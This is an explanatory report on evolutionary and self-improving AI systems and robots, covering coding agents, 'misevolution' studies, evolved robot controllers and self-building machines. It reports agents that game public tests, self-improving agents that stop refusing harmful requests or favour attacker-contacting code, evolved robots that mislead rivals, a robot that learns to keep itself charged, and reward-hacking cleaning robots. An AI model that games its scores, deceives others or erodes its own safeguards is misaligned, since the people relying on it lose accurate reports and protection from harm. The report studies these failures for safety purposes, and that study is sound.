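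How people set up the problem often mattered more than the search. In one case, AlphaEvolve and the three methods tested by Gideoni and colleagues all lowered a mathematical bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem, their three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of 100 rounds each, across four systems. The best program was typically four to six steps from the starting program, and most of the other work did not contribute to it. About 30 per cent of the lines the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

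Much of the progress made late in runs on mathematical problems came from adjusting numbers. Pelleriti and colleagues took 15 programs from the middle of runs and tuned their numerical settings with a standard method that needed only 24 tests. Thirteen of the tuned programs equalled or beat the best program of the whole run. They also returned to 36 moments when a run had set a new best score and gave a model the same prompt ten times. The model almost never reproduced the original program, but its new programs typically reached 76 per cent of the original score. Success depended more on what the model could do with that prompt than on a rare lucky mutation.

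Selection can also reward luck or faults in the test. On programming contests, two of the four systems often produced programs that improved on the public tests but did worse on hidden ones. Gideoni and colleagues saw a similar effect with methods that design agents for mathematics questions. The winning designs scored well partly by chance, and they did worse on new questions than a simple majority vote among several answers.

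The effect of choosing among parents differs between tasks. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, where each improvement builds on earlier ones, removing this choice nearly stopped progress. In short searches for a single good program, removing it often made little difference. In both cases, the language model supplied most of the knowledge. More generations alone would therefore add less than the speed argument implies, while a better model could improve every proposal.

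### Misevolution

Misevolution is unintended, harmful change in an agent caused by its own self-improvement. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for it in agents that improve themselves in four ways: retraining the model, storing memories, making tools and reorganising the workflow.

Models that trained on tasks they wrote themselves became less safe in every case tested. Shao and colleagues followed two models through 200 training steps and found that safety declined gradually. A computer-using agent that trained on its own failures stopped refusing harmful instructions and began clicking phishing links it had previously avoided. Extra safety training helped only slightly, raising one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, which was still below its level before self-training.

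Memory could do similar damage without any change to the model. A coding agent spent three rounds solving software problems and writing down the strategies that worked. It refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4 per cent when it could read its notes. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

In another test, Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models invented records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The models often copied whatever had earned good ratings, even when it harmed the customer or the company. One medical agent told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. On average, 71.8 per cent of responses were unsafe, compared with none when the models had no memory. In a simulation of 100 customer conversations, an agent behaved steadily until it granted an unreasonable refund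 and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings. Telling models to treat memories as references and not as rules reduced the unsafe share to 51.4 per cent.

The tool experiments used 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task of each pair, an agent could make a tool for a harmless purpose, such as unpacking a compressed file. In the second, it could reuse the tool where carelessness was dangerous, for instance on a file built to overwrite system data. Across eight models, 65.5 per cent of the second tasks ended unsafely. Some of these failures reflect ordinary insecure programming, which language models also produce when they do not reuse tools. Agents were even worse at judging other people's tools. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, and the most cautious of six models rejected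 only 7.3 per cent of these copies. An explicit instruction to check for safety raised that to 69 per cent.

AFlow, a program that revises an agent's workflow, spent 20 rounds improving how an agent solved short programming problems. The final version wrote three answers, then combined them or picked the best. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, and the success rate of attacks rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent. The selection step favoured detailed answers, so it chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message. Adding a safety instruction to that step lowered the attack success rate only to 77.5 per cent.

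### Populations and single agents

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine meet all four conditions for evolution by selection. Both systems copy programs, the copies inherit code, a language model varies that code, and a program's score affects whether it leaves descendants. People choose how programs are scored, so both systems fit the breeder scenario regardless of one's view on the dispute over domesticated AI.

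Evolution strategies are a borderline case of evolution, because all the variants contribute to a single successor instead of leaving offspring of their own. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, for very large networks and small enough changes, the update approaches the gradient update. In that respect the method is closer to ordinary training than to Avida.

Most of the agents in the misevolution experiments did not evolve as part of a population. Shao and colleagues define self-evolution as a rule that changes a single agent based on a record of its actions and the feedback it received. AFlow is an exception because it tries many workflows and keeps those that score well.

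The safety losses are therefore weak evidence that competition among machines produces selfish traits. The refund habit brought the service agent good ratings but did not cause it to be copied. A ban on self-copying AI would not have prevented the losses. Even if Boudry is right that blind selection would need thousands of generations to produce a desire to dominate, an agent can become unsafe much faster, as the coding agent did after three rounds of taking notes.

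Learning and selection could also combine, since memories could supply the inherited variation that self-copying agents would otherwise lack. Suppose a company runs 1,000 service agents, and every month it replaces the 100 lowest-rated agents with copies of the 100 highest-rated, including their memories. If one agent has learned that giving unreasonable refunds brings top ratings, the number of agents with this habit doubles every month until it passes 100, and then grows by 100 a month. After 11 months, or 11 generations, the company would have unintentionally bred the habit into more than half of its agents.

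## Experiments with evolved controllers on physical robots

A robot that fails a test can break or hit somebody, while a software agent that fails usually wastes only computing time. Researchers can evolve a robot's controller in a simulator and then copy it to the robot. This is fast, but the results depend on how well the simulator matches the real machine. They can also use embodied evolution, in which every variant drives a physical robot. This avoids the simulator's errors, but each test takes as long as the movement itself.

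### Evolving on the robot

Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, describe an early embodied experiment with Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 55 millimetres wide that weighs 70 grams. Eight infrared sensors detected nearby walls, six of them on one side of the robot and two on the other. The robot drove round a looped corridor measuring about 80 by 50 centimetres, while a cable supplied power and linked it to the workstation that ran the controllers. Each controller was a small neural network. At every step it earned

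score = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

where V is the average speed of the wheels, Δv is the difference between their speeds and i is the reading of the most active sensor, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the three parts multiply, a controller had to do reasonably well on all of them. Spinning on the spot gave a high V but also a large Δv, so it earned almost nothing.

Each generation had 80 controllers. Each controller drove the robot for 80 actions of 0.3 seconds, or 24 seconds. The computer then sent random commands to the wheels for five seconds so that the next controller would not start where the last one had got stuck. A generation therefore took about 39 minutes, and 100 generations took 65 hours. By about the 50th generation, the best controllers were completing smooth laps without touching the walls.

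The evolved controllers also acquired habits that nobody had specified. The robot was round and could drive equally well in both directions, but the controllers evolved to drive with the six sensors in front, because those that drove the other way got stuck in corners. The best controllers never went faster than 48 millimetres per second, although the robot could reach 80. The sensors and motors updated only every 0.3 seconds, so at full speed the robot would often have hit a wall before detecting it.

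In a second experiment, described in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada gave the robot a simulated battery that lasted about 20 seconds. The battery recharged instantly whenever the robot crossed a black patch in one corner, beside a small tower of lamps. The score no longer included a reward for driving straight, and it included none for reaching the patch. A controller could score fairly well by circling in the middle of the arena until its battery ran out. But the score added up over a controller's life, and a controller that recharged could live up to three times as long.

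This run used 100 controllers and 240 generations, and it took ten days. Floreano and Mondada estimated that it would have taken about six years with Khepera's real battery, which lasts 40 minutes and needs another 30 to charge. The best controller of the last generation drove the robot across the arena at nearly full speed and returned it to the patch with about a tenth of its charge left, less than two seconds before it would have stopped. When the researchers placed the robot near the patch with a full battery, it avoided the patch, but with a low battery it drove straight there.

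The result bears on the argument that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal. Nobody rewarded the robot for keeping its battery charged, but it had to do so to keep collecting points. A network with five internal neurons could produce the behaviour, but the researchers had made it easy to discover by putting the charging patch in a bare arena 45 centimetres long, where a robot could cross it by accident. When they added small obstacles, the robot did not learn to recharge regularly. They then added the obstacles only after it had learned to find the patch, but after almost 1,000 hours the best controllers could reach the patch from only a few starting positions.

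A later overview, *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010), reports that a few hundred generations are enough to evolve collision-free movement, homing, and strategies for chasing and escaping. Running that many generations on physical robots takes days or weeks of continuous operation, so most researchers have preferred simulators.

### The reality gap

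A controller that works in a simulator may fail on the real robot, and researchers call this difference in behaviour the reality gap. No simulator includes everything that affects a real robot, or models what it does include exactly. Evolution makes these faults more serious because it favours controllers that exploit them to score well. Faults in robot simulators can be much less obvious than the one the aircraft-cable software exploited.

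Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, measured how Khepera's sensors and motors behaved and built a simulator from the results. They evolved controllers for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and approaching a lamp, with three levels of random noise in the simulated sensors and motors. One level was zero, one matched the noise they had measured on the robot, and one was double that. They ran evolution five times for each combination, loaded the resulting controllers onto the real Khepera and scored out of ten how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. The average scores were:

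| Noise in the simulator | Avoiding obstacles | Approaching a lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The researchers gave these scores by eye and from only five runs, so the averages are only a rough guide. Individual controllers show more clearly what went wrong. One that evolved without noise circled the simulated room by turning exactly 90 degrees every time. It could not sense obstacles on one side, but this did not matter in the simulator because its path never varied. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off course and hit things on its blind side.

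Too much noise in the simulator caused the opposite problem. One lamp-seeking controller used a sensor on each side of the robot to drive the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both signals were slightly too weak to turn the wheels. The simulator's doubled noise regularly pushed both signals over the threshold, and the simulated robot moved forward. The real sensors were less noisy, so the real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

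Simulation saved time. An obstacle-avoidance run tested 1,000 controllers for 40 simulated seconds each, which would have taken at least 11 hours on a real robot. A workstation finished the run in about 40 minutes, roughly 17 times faster than real time. Floreano and Mondada's run took 65 hours partly because it tested more controllers, 8,000 in total.

### Making the simulator unreliable on purpose

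Accurate simulators are slow to build and slow to run. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, discusses an objection by the roboticists Maja Matarić and Dave Cliff, who argued that simulators of more complicated robots would become so expensive that they lost their advantage over real-world evolution. Jakobi's answer was to stop trying to make everything accurate, and he proposed three steps:

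1. Choose the few interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the task really needs, and model those.
2. Change everything else in the simulator at random from one trial to the next. A controller that depends on any of it will then succeed in some trials and fail in others, so it will lose to controllers that ignore it.
3. Vary the chosen interactions slightly as well, so that the winning controllers can tolerate errors in the model.

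The changes have to happen between trials, because noise that is always present is itself a dependable feature of the simulator. Controllers can evolve to rely on it, as the lamp-seeking controller did.

To test the method, Jakobi evolved Khepera controllers for a T-shaped maze. The robot passed a lamp on one side of the corridor and then had to turn towards that side at the junction, which required a simple memory. The simulator had about 300 lines of code. It modelled the walls of an endless straight corridor rather than a full maze, and randomly varied what the sensors detected at the junction. In a second test, controllers for a camera-carrying robot had to tell a triangle from a square and steer towards the triangle. In both tests, controllers that scored reliably in the simulators worked robustly on the real robots.

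With too much variation, no reliable controller evolves. The method also prevents evolution from using helpful features of the real world that the designer left out. However, Seth found in a simulated version of the Khepera homing task that high noise could speed up evolution and lead to more complex behaviour.

Engineers now use much the same idea under the name "domain randomisation". In each simulated trial they change quantities such as friction, the robot's weight, the strength of its motors and the delay in its sensors. In 2019, OpenAI used it to train a human-like robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, widening the range of random changes whenever the controller performed well enough within the current range. The real hand solved the cube in about 60 per cent of attempts, but in only 20 per cent when the cube was as scrambled as possible. Other methods correct the simulator.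 ASAP, a 2025 method for humanoid robots, records how a real robot's movements differ from the simulated ones, learns a correction from the recordings and continues training the controller in the corrected simulator.

None of these methods guarantees a safe transfer. Random variation protects against errors within its range, but the designer still has to think of what to vary. If every simulated floor is dry, the controller will be untested on wet floors when it is put into a physical robot.

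### Robots that withhold or mislead

Some of the best evidence on which traits selection produces comes from robots that could signal to one another. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, put groups of ten robots in an arena three metres square with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. For every 0.05 seconds, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light carried no penalty, but attracting other robots to the food could lower a robot's score, because only eight fitted round it and they sometimes pushed one another away.

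The population consisted of 100 groups of ten robots and evolved for 500 generations. The researchers varied whether the members of a group were genetically identical or unrelated, and whether the computer bred from the 200 best individual robots or from robots in the 20 best groups. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times.

The researchers evolved the controllers in a simulator. Each group had ten one-minute trials, so one generation would have taken almost 17 hours in a single real arena, and the 80 runs about 76 years. They then loaded evolved controllers onto physical robots, where the controllers behaved as they had in simulation.

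Useful signals evolved when the robots were identical and whole groups were selected. In 12 of the 20 runs, the robots lit up near the food and the others approached the light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those the others avoided the light. Signalling at the food worked better, averaging a score of 260 against 197, but none of these runs switched from one system to the other in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed its signal or its response alone would have been misunderstood. Useful signals also evolved when identical robots were selected individually and when unrelated robots were selected by group.

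Unrelated robots selected individually instead tended to switch on their lights away from the food, and in 17 of 20 runs the others were still drawn to blue light. These groups collected less food than similar groups whose lights the researchers had disabled. Floreano and colleagues suggest that early robots flashed at random, so most of the light came from robots crowded around the food, and following it led others there. Robots that lit up elsewhere then drew competitors away.

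Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, examined this case more closely in the same kind of simulator. They again used 1,000 unrelated robots, bred from the best 200 individuals, and ran the experiment 20 times for 500 generations each. First they forced the robots to flash at random, and the robots quickly evolved to approach the light. Then they let flashing evolve. The information the light gave about the food peaked at generation 16 and fell sharply over the next 30 generations, as robots that stayed dark near the food outcompeted those that lit up.

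The information never disappeared completely. As it declined, robots responded less to the light, so a robot that lit up near the food attracted fewer rivals and was harmed less. Selection for staying dark therefore weakened. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time.

Mitri and colleagues call this suppressing information, while National Geographic's headline is *Robots evolve to deceive one another*. The 2007 experiment comes closer to deception, because robots shone a misleading light as well as withholding a useful one. In both cases, "deception" means only that one robot's behaviour leads others to act against their own interests and for its benefit. The controllers in the 2007 experiment had 30 connections between their sensors and outputs, and their only memory was a fading trace of recent contact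 with food or poison. They could not represent what another robot believed, let alone intend to change it.

This is still deception in the biological sense that Boudry found missing in language models, since misleading the others helped a controller to leave copies. It also supports the claim by Müller and colleagues that competition between replicators can produce deception in very simple systems. But the experiment was a breeder scenario throughout, and the same robots became helpful when the researchers changed who counted as a winner. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (Winfield, 2024) describes a similar result from Lausanne with robots that pushed objects to a nest. Unrelated robots evolved to push small objects alone, while related robots cooperated to push large ones, even though this lowered their individual scores.

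The practical danger in breeding a fleet of robots therefore comes from how the breeder ranks them. If a company copied the software of its most productive individual robots, it would be selecting much as Mitri and colleagues did, and a robot could rise in the ranking by slowing down its neighbours.

### Thousands of simulated robots at once

Engineers now usually train controllers of this kind with reinforcement learning instead of evolution. A single controller tries actions, receives a reward after each step, and changes its parameters so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely. It gets feedback many times a second, instead of one score for a whole trial.

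Much of the recent speed comes from simulating many robots on a graphics card. In 2021, Nikita Rudin and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Nvidia simulated thousands of copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, on a single card. Training took less than four minutes for flat ground and about 20 minutes for uneven ground, and the controller then worked on the real robot. At the speed of a real robot, 4,096 simulated robots together gather 57 days of practice in 20 minutes. In late 2025, Younggyo Seo and colleagues reported training walking controllers for two humanoid robot models in 15 minutes on one gaming graphics card, and they ran the controllers on the physical robots.

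These thousands of robots all run the same controller, and their experience goes into one shared update. No robot leaves more copies than another, so they are not a population in the evolutionary sense, and selfish traits cannot spread among them.

Training time is also a poor measure of reliability. Rare falls, like rare software failures, take a lot of testing to rule out. To show that a robot falls less than once in 1,000 hours, engineers would need about 3,000 hours of walking without a fall, and a faster graphics card would not reduce that time.

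### Language models that write the score

Evolution has returned as a way to find reward functions for reinforcement learning. Eureka, a system that researchers at Nvidia and several universities presented in 2023, gives the language model GPT-4 a description of a task and the simulator's code. The model writes 16 reward functions, and reinforcement learning trains a controller with each. The system then gives the model the best reward function, with its training statistics, and prompts it for improved versions. A search typically lasts five rounds. Eureka's rewards led to better results than rewards written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks. One of its controllers made a simulated hand spin a pen.

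DrEureka, which followed in 2024, applied the idea to physical robots. It prompts the language model for a reward that also keeps the movement safe, since a reward for speed alone can favour jerky movements that damage motors. It then tests the trained controller in simulators with different physics to find the conditions in which it still works. The language model uses these results to set ranges for friction, weight and other quantities, and the system trains the final controllers across those ranges. A real four-legged robot walked 34 per cent faster with the resulting controller than with one trained using settings designed by people, and covered 20 per cent more distance. The method also trained the robot to balance and walk on a yoga ball.

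The genotype here is the text of a reward function, and a generation lasts as long as it takes to train a controller. If training takes 15 minutes and 16 graphics cards work in parallel, five generations take 75 minutes and produce 80 controllers. These generations are far slower than ones that take a fraction of a second, but each accomplishes much more. As with AlphaEvolve, most of the knowledge comes from the language model, and most of the learning happens through gradient descent.

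### Does the speed argument cover both methods?

The first of the five claims is that generations in software are fast. Reinforcement learning has much the same advantage, because simulators shorten practice from weeks to minutes. Evolution can also use parallel computing. In 2017, OpenAI researchers used evolution strategies on 1,440 processors to train a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes.

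A reinforcement learner that collected points only while its battery lasted could also learn to recharge, as the evolved Khepera did. Reinforcement learning lacks the competition between variants that made the robots of Mitri and colleagues hide their food. Several learners with conflicting rewards might still learn to mislead one another, but they would do so because it brought them reward, and the habit would not need to spread by copying.

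The speed argument is therefore strongest as a warning about oversight. A team can now produce a new controller in less time than it takes to test the old one properly. Testing each of the 80 controllers from the Eureka example for one hour on a single real robot would take 80 hours, more than 60 times as long as training. Under commercial pressure, a team may test only the highest scorers, including any that scored highly by exploiting a fault.

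### From a bad score to a physical hazard

Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to explain how such faults could do harm. The example comes from a 2016 AI safety paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, but Lehman supposes that the robot's controller has evolved.

If the score rewards the robot for reaching a dirty patch of floor quickly, a controller that knocks over a vase on the way scores as well as one that goes round it, or better if the detour takes time. This is called a side effect, because the robot does the rewarded task but damages something that the score leaves out. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but an office also contains laptops, cables and people's feet, and nobody can list in advance everything the robot might damage.

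A misspecified score causes a different problem, because the robot can earn points without doing the job. If it gets a point for every mess it cleans up, it can score highly by making messes first. If it earns points for the amount of dirt it collects, it can raise its score by tipping over a plant. A person who checks each room with a quick glance may end up selecting robots that push the rubbish under a rug. Researchers using a simulator can rewrite the score when they notice such tricks, as Sims did with the creatures that fell over, but a robot in an office may break something the first time it tries one.

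A correct score doesn't remove the danger, because evolution has to try bad controllers to reject them. A heavy penalty for breaking a vase has no effect until some controller breaks one. A small mutation can also make a safe controller unsafe. Floreano and Mondada's navigation run tested 8,000 controllers, and if just one in a hundred had moved dangerously, 80 tests would have been dangerous. Their robot spent much of its time crashing into walls, but at full speed it had about 0.0002 joules of kinetic energy. A 70-kilogram humanoid walking at one metre per second has 35 joules, more than 150,000 times as much.

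Most of these failures are harmless in simulation, but Lehman points out that embodied evolution lacks this protection. The same problem returns if engineers keep evolving a controller after transferring it to the robot, which is a common way to recover performance lost in the reality gap. Floreano reports in *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments* that populations with the homing behaviour adapted very rapidly to important changes in their surroundings. Such rapid adaptation is useful in a robot that has to work in a new building, but a safety test done before the move may no longer apply to the controller in use.

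Lehman suspects that safe exploration will always need some human oversight, either from people who stop dangerous actions or from a model trained on their judgements. He says the experiments so far offer little reassurance because researchers usually build arenas that contain only what the task needs, so a robot has nothing valuable to break and nobody to injure. When a robot is damaged, researchers seldom think it worth publishing.

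## Experiments in which robot bodies evolve or machines build machines

A computer can load a new controller onto a robot in seconds. A new body takes longer because, as *EMERGE Modular Robot* points out, somebody or something has to manufacture it. Since 2000, researchers have tried to hand that work to machines, and some have let the bodies evolve as well. These are the main projects:

| Project | What was inherited, and what varied | What machines did | What people did | Generations | Time for one robot |
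|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOLEM (2000): crawling robots made of bars | Numbers describing bars, motors and neurons; all could mutate | Evolved the designs in simulation, printed the bodies | Snapped in the motors | 300 to 600, all simulated | 12 to 22 hours of printing |
| Molecubes (2005): a tower of cubes that builds a second tower | Shape and program; nothing varied | Stacked the cubes | Made the cubes and put them within reach | Identical copies only | 2.5 minutes of stacking |
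| Cambridge "mother robot" (2015): an arm that glues cubes together | One to five genes for parts, positions and motor settings; mutation and mixing | Built and tested each robot | Took robots apart, steadied some during building | 10 physical ones in each of five runs | About 10 minutes, with the test |
| Robot Baby (2016): two walking robots and their offspring | A plan of the body; mixing and mutation | Printed the parts | Assembled the robots | One child | About a day |
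| Autonomous Robot Evolution (from 2019): printed skeletons with ready-made parts | Body shape and position of parts; mutation | Printed and, by 2023, fully assembled the robots | Made the parts; in 2019 also fitted the wheels | 200 in the 2019 simulation | Several hours of printing |
| Fast computer design (2023): a soft walking robot | Nothing; a computer revised one design | Designed the robot, printed moulds | Cast and sealed the silicone | None | Under 30 seconds to design, then casting and curing |

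### Printing the winners

In *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, Lipson and Pollack (2000) connected artificial evolution to an automatic builder, as far as they knew for the first time. Their program, GOLEM, assembled simulated robots from bars, motors that lengthen or shorten a bar, and artificial neurons. It started with 200 designs that had no parts. Mutations added, removed or altered parts, and GOLEM scored each robot by how far it moved in 12 cycles of its neural network. Several tens of generations usually passed before any robot moved, because movement required a network with a changing output and a motor connected to it.

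Each run tested about 100,000 designs. A commercial 3D printer then made three of the winners, each in one piece with its joints already in place. The robots had no sensors, so they could only repeat a fixed pattern of movement. After an adjustment for the smaller size of the printed bodies, one robot covered 38.4 centimetres, compared with 38.5 in simulation. The other two covered 22.5 and 23.4 centimetres, compared with 59.6 and 85.1 in simulation, because their limbs slipped on the floor. The search had already ended, so these results could not influence it.

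GOLEM also unintentionally favoured simple robots when it ran on 16 processors at once. Simple robots finished their tests sooner than complicated ones and so reproduced more often, although the score did not reward simplicity.

Lipson and Pollack called the evolutionary program and the printer together "a primitive replicating robot", though the printed robots could not make anything. The researchers added that the technology was many steps away from being dangerous.

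### Why identical copies cannot evolve

Molecubes came closer to reproducing themselves. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios, Adams and Lipson, 2005) describes these ten-centimetre cubes, each with two halves that swivel against each other. According to science reporter Peter Weiss, each cube contains a motor, electromagnets to pick up or release other cubes, and a microprocessor that stores the sequence of movements. A tower of four cubes bends down, collects loose cubes and stacks them into a second tower. Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves* reports that the unfinished copy helps build itself.

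The towers reproduce but do not evolve. When all the robots have the same shape and program and copying is exact, both terms of the Price equation are zero, and repeated copying would produce no new kind of tower. If there were two designs at the start, the one that copied faster could displace the other, but change would then stop.

Building errors would not let Molecubes evolve either. If a tower stacked a cube crookedly, the copy would differ from its parent, but the programs in its cubes would still describe the original movements. The fault might stop the copy from reproducing, but it would not be inherited. Eiben and colleagues classify Molecubes as non-evolvable because they have no genotype and each copy is identical.

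The fifth claim, about wide spread, does not depend on variation, because identical machines could still cause harm by multiplying. The supply of parts limited Molecubes. If the towers doubled in number every two and a half minutes and had 4,000 spare cubes, they would use up the cubes in about 25 minutes and stop multiplying.

### Testing every body in the real world

A few researchers have evolved physical robot bodies without first selecting the winners in a simulator. One team built swimming robots to study how backbones evolved. *Real-World Evolution of Robot Morphologies* (Jelisavcic, De Carlo and colleagues, 2017) reports that building each new generation by hand took weeks, so the team completed only a few experiments of a few generations each.

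An industrial robot arm made evolving physical robots much faster. In *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015) programmed a "mother robot" to build robots by gluing together wooden cubes and larger, motorized cubes. Each gene specified one cube, where to attach it and, if it had a motor, how it should move. The arm carried the finished robot to a test area, where a camera measured how far it crawled in a few seconds. The computer copied the best robots' genotypes unchanged into the next generation and filled the other places by mutation or by combining genes from two parents.

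The five runs tested 500 robots in all. In each run, the three best robots of the last generation were faster on average than the three best of the first. On soft foam, for example, their average speed rose from 2.8 to 6.7 centimetres per second. According to the University of Cambridge's *On the origin of (robot) species*, each robot took ten minutes to design, build and test, so a generation of ten took about 100 minutes. People took every robot apart afterwards and removed the glue, although the university describes the process as free of human intervention.

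In four of the runs, one type of body took over the population. The arm could lift only 550 grams, which limited a robot to three motorised cubes, and it could not build anything that would topple while partly built. In the fifth run, people held unstable robots upright while the arm worked. This run produced the most varied bodies and the highest final speed, 7.2 centimetres per second, although it had started with successful designs from earlier runs.

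Complicated bodies were harder to vary. About 19 per cent of mutated one-gene robots failed a check for designs that could not be built or would not work, compared with 55 per cent of mutated three-gene robots. A simulator can discard such designs with very little computation, but each one leaves evolution with fewer workable ways to change the body.

### Two parents and one child

In the Robot Baby project at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, Jelisavcic and colleagues built two parent robots, a "spider" and a "gecko", from printed blocks, motors and small computers. Each robot spent 20 to 30 minutes learning to walk towards a red light. When both had reached it, they exchanged messages over a wireless network and sent their genotypes to a server. The server swapped parts of the two body plans and added mutations, and people assembled the resulting child.

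The child inherited its body plan but not its parents' skill at walking, which it had to learn for itself. The experiment also involved no real selection, since each parent had only one possible partner and accepted it automatically. Jelisavcic and colleagues say they demonstrated one reproduction cycle and did not try to create an evolving population.

Printing one block took three hours. The team estimated that, with blocks printed in advance, it could assemble at least six robots a day and keep a population of up to 40 in an 80-square-metre arena. At six a day, replacing all 40 would take almost a week. At that rate, 300 generations, as in GOLEM's shorter runs, would take about five and a half years.

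### What the hardware rules out

The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, a collaboration between British and Dutch universities, aimed to assemble robots without human help. Its robots have a printed plastic skeleton and ready-made "organs", such as wheels, sensors, joints and a head containing a computer and battery. *The ARE Robot Fabricator* (Hale, Buchanan and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated the first version of the assembly system. A robot arm attached organs and plugged in their cables, but people still had to carry the skeleton from the printer and fit the wheels. *Practical hardware for evolvable robots* (Angus, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) reports that machines could by then do the whole job, from digital design to finished robot.

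Automation limited the shapes that could evolve. The printer built upwards from a flat plate, so every robot had a flat underside, where wheels, legs and ground clearance matter most. The head took up much of the plate, leaving only a narrow margin around it for other parts, and most of the evolved robots were flat and ring-shaped.

Electrical problems also limited the robots' design. A motor draws a surge of current when it starts or strains, which lowers the voltage for everything else on the same battery. If the voltage falls too far, the robot's computer restarts. Angus and colleagues added voltage regulators and limited each motor's current, but a robot could still have at most four legs strong enough to walk on, with two joints each. Simulated robots don't have these problems unless someone programs them in.

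The project tried both rejecting and automatically repairing designs that could not be built. Rejecting them ended many lines of descent and reduced the variety of the population. Repairing them preserved more variety but weakened the link between genotype and body, because a small mutation could then have no effect or a large one. Angus and colleagues present their system as a source of lessons rather than a success to copy.

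Evolution still produced some useful tricks. One robot had a wedge of plastic that pushed it round corners, so it didn't need to sense them. Another had wheels on only one side and drove straight because its free-rolling balls caught in the gaps between floor tiles, so it might behave quite differently on a smooth floor.

### Design in seconds

Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient automatic design of robots*, used gradients instead of evolution to design a robot's whole body. They started with a soft block, 20 by 14 centimetres, with 64 holes and 64 patches of muscle in random places. Their simulator calculated how moving or resizing each hole, or moving each patch, would affect the robot's speed. The computer then changed all the holes and patches at once and repeated the process nine times.

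The first design barely moved, and the tenth covered half its own length per second. Another 99 random starting blocks gave similar results. Most developed two or three legs, although nobody had specified legs. In the same number of tests, ten random designs moved forward little or not at all.

The physical robot was much slower to make. People filled printed moulds with silicone, waited for it to set and sealed the two halves together. An external air supply powered the muscles, and the team coated the robot and the ground with cornstarch to match the friction in the simulator. The robot moved significantly further than an unoptimised one, so the design still worked outside the simulator under these conditions.

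Slow building limits how much time faster design can save. If a design takes a day to compute and 12 hours to print, the whole process takes 36 hours. Cutting the computation to 30 seconds makes that step 2,880 times faster, but the whole process only about three times faster.

### Robots made from ready-made parts

Two projects from 2025 avoid most of the manufacturing by rearranging finished modules. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) describes legs that each have their own battery, processor, sensors and powerful motor. A single leg can move on its own, and people can bolt several together into a larger robot. An algorithm searches for good combinations. These robots are agile, whereas earlier modular robots were mostly small, slow and weak. However, people still have to take them apart and rebuild them.

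*Robot metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2025), from Lipson's group, now at Columbia University, went further by letting robots add parts to themselves. The basic part, the Truss Link, is a motorised bar that can lengthen, shorten and attach to other bars by its magnetic ends. Robots made of these links can add links from their surroundings or from other robots. Tech Briefs' *Robots That Eat Robots?* reports that a pyramid-shaped robot picked up an extra link, used it as a walking stick and went downhill more than 66 per cent faster.

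This is growth and repair, not evolution, because the robots pass no inherited description to a next generation. The total number of links stays the same, so a robot can gain a link only from a stockpile or from another robot. If such robots reproduced with variation, a tendency to take parts from machines still in use could become a selfish trait.

### Batteries, motors and chips

All these projects relied on parts that the robots could not make. Each motorised cube in Cambridge contained a hobby motor, a lithium battery, a small controller board and a wireless chip, all from commercial suppliers. Eiben and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no 3D printer could produce a complete robot with a processor, battery, sensors and motors, though they expected this to change.

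Lipson regards self-replication as a matter of degree, The Engineer reported when Molecubes appeared. Molecubes depended heavily on their surroundings, since they got power from the table and finished cubes from the researchers. A robot that could also print its own plastic frame would depend on people a little less but would still need chips. A new chip factory costs billions of dollars, takes years to build and requires very pure materials and specialised machines from many countries. People could therefore stop a population of self-building robots by cutting off the supply of a single essential part, once the robots had used up any stocks they could reach.

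### How building time limits the speed argument

Building each robot makes every test longer, which increases the generation time. The simulators in the earlier example took 0.06 seconds per generation, so they could finish 100,000 generations in the 100 minutes that the mother robot needed for one. One machine would need about 137 years to print all 100,000 designs from a GOLEM run, even at 12 hours each.

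Adding printers would shorten each generation, but even with one printer per robot, a generation would last at least 12 hours and a thousand generations would take at least 500 days. The claim that generations last a fraction of a second therefore holds only for simulated bodies.

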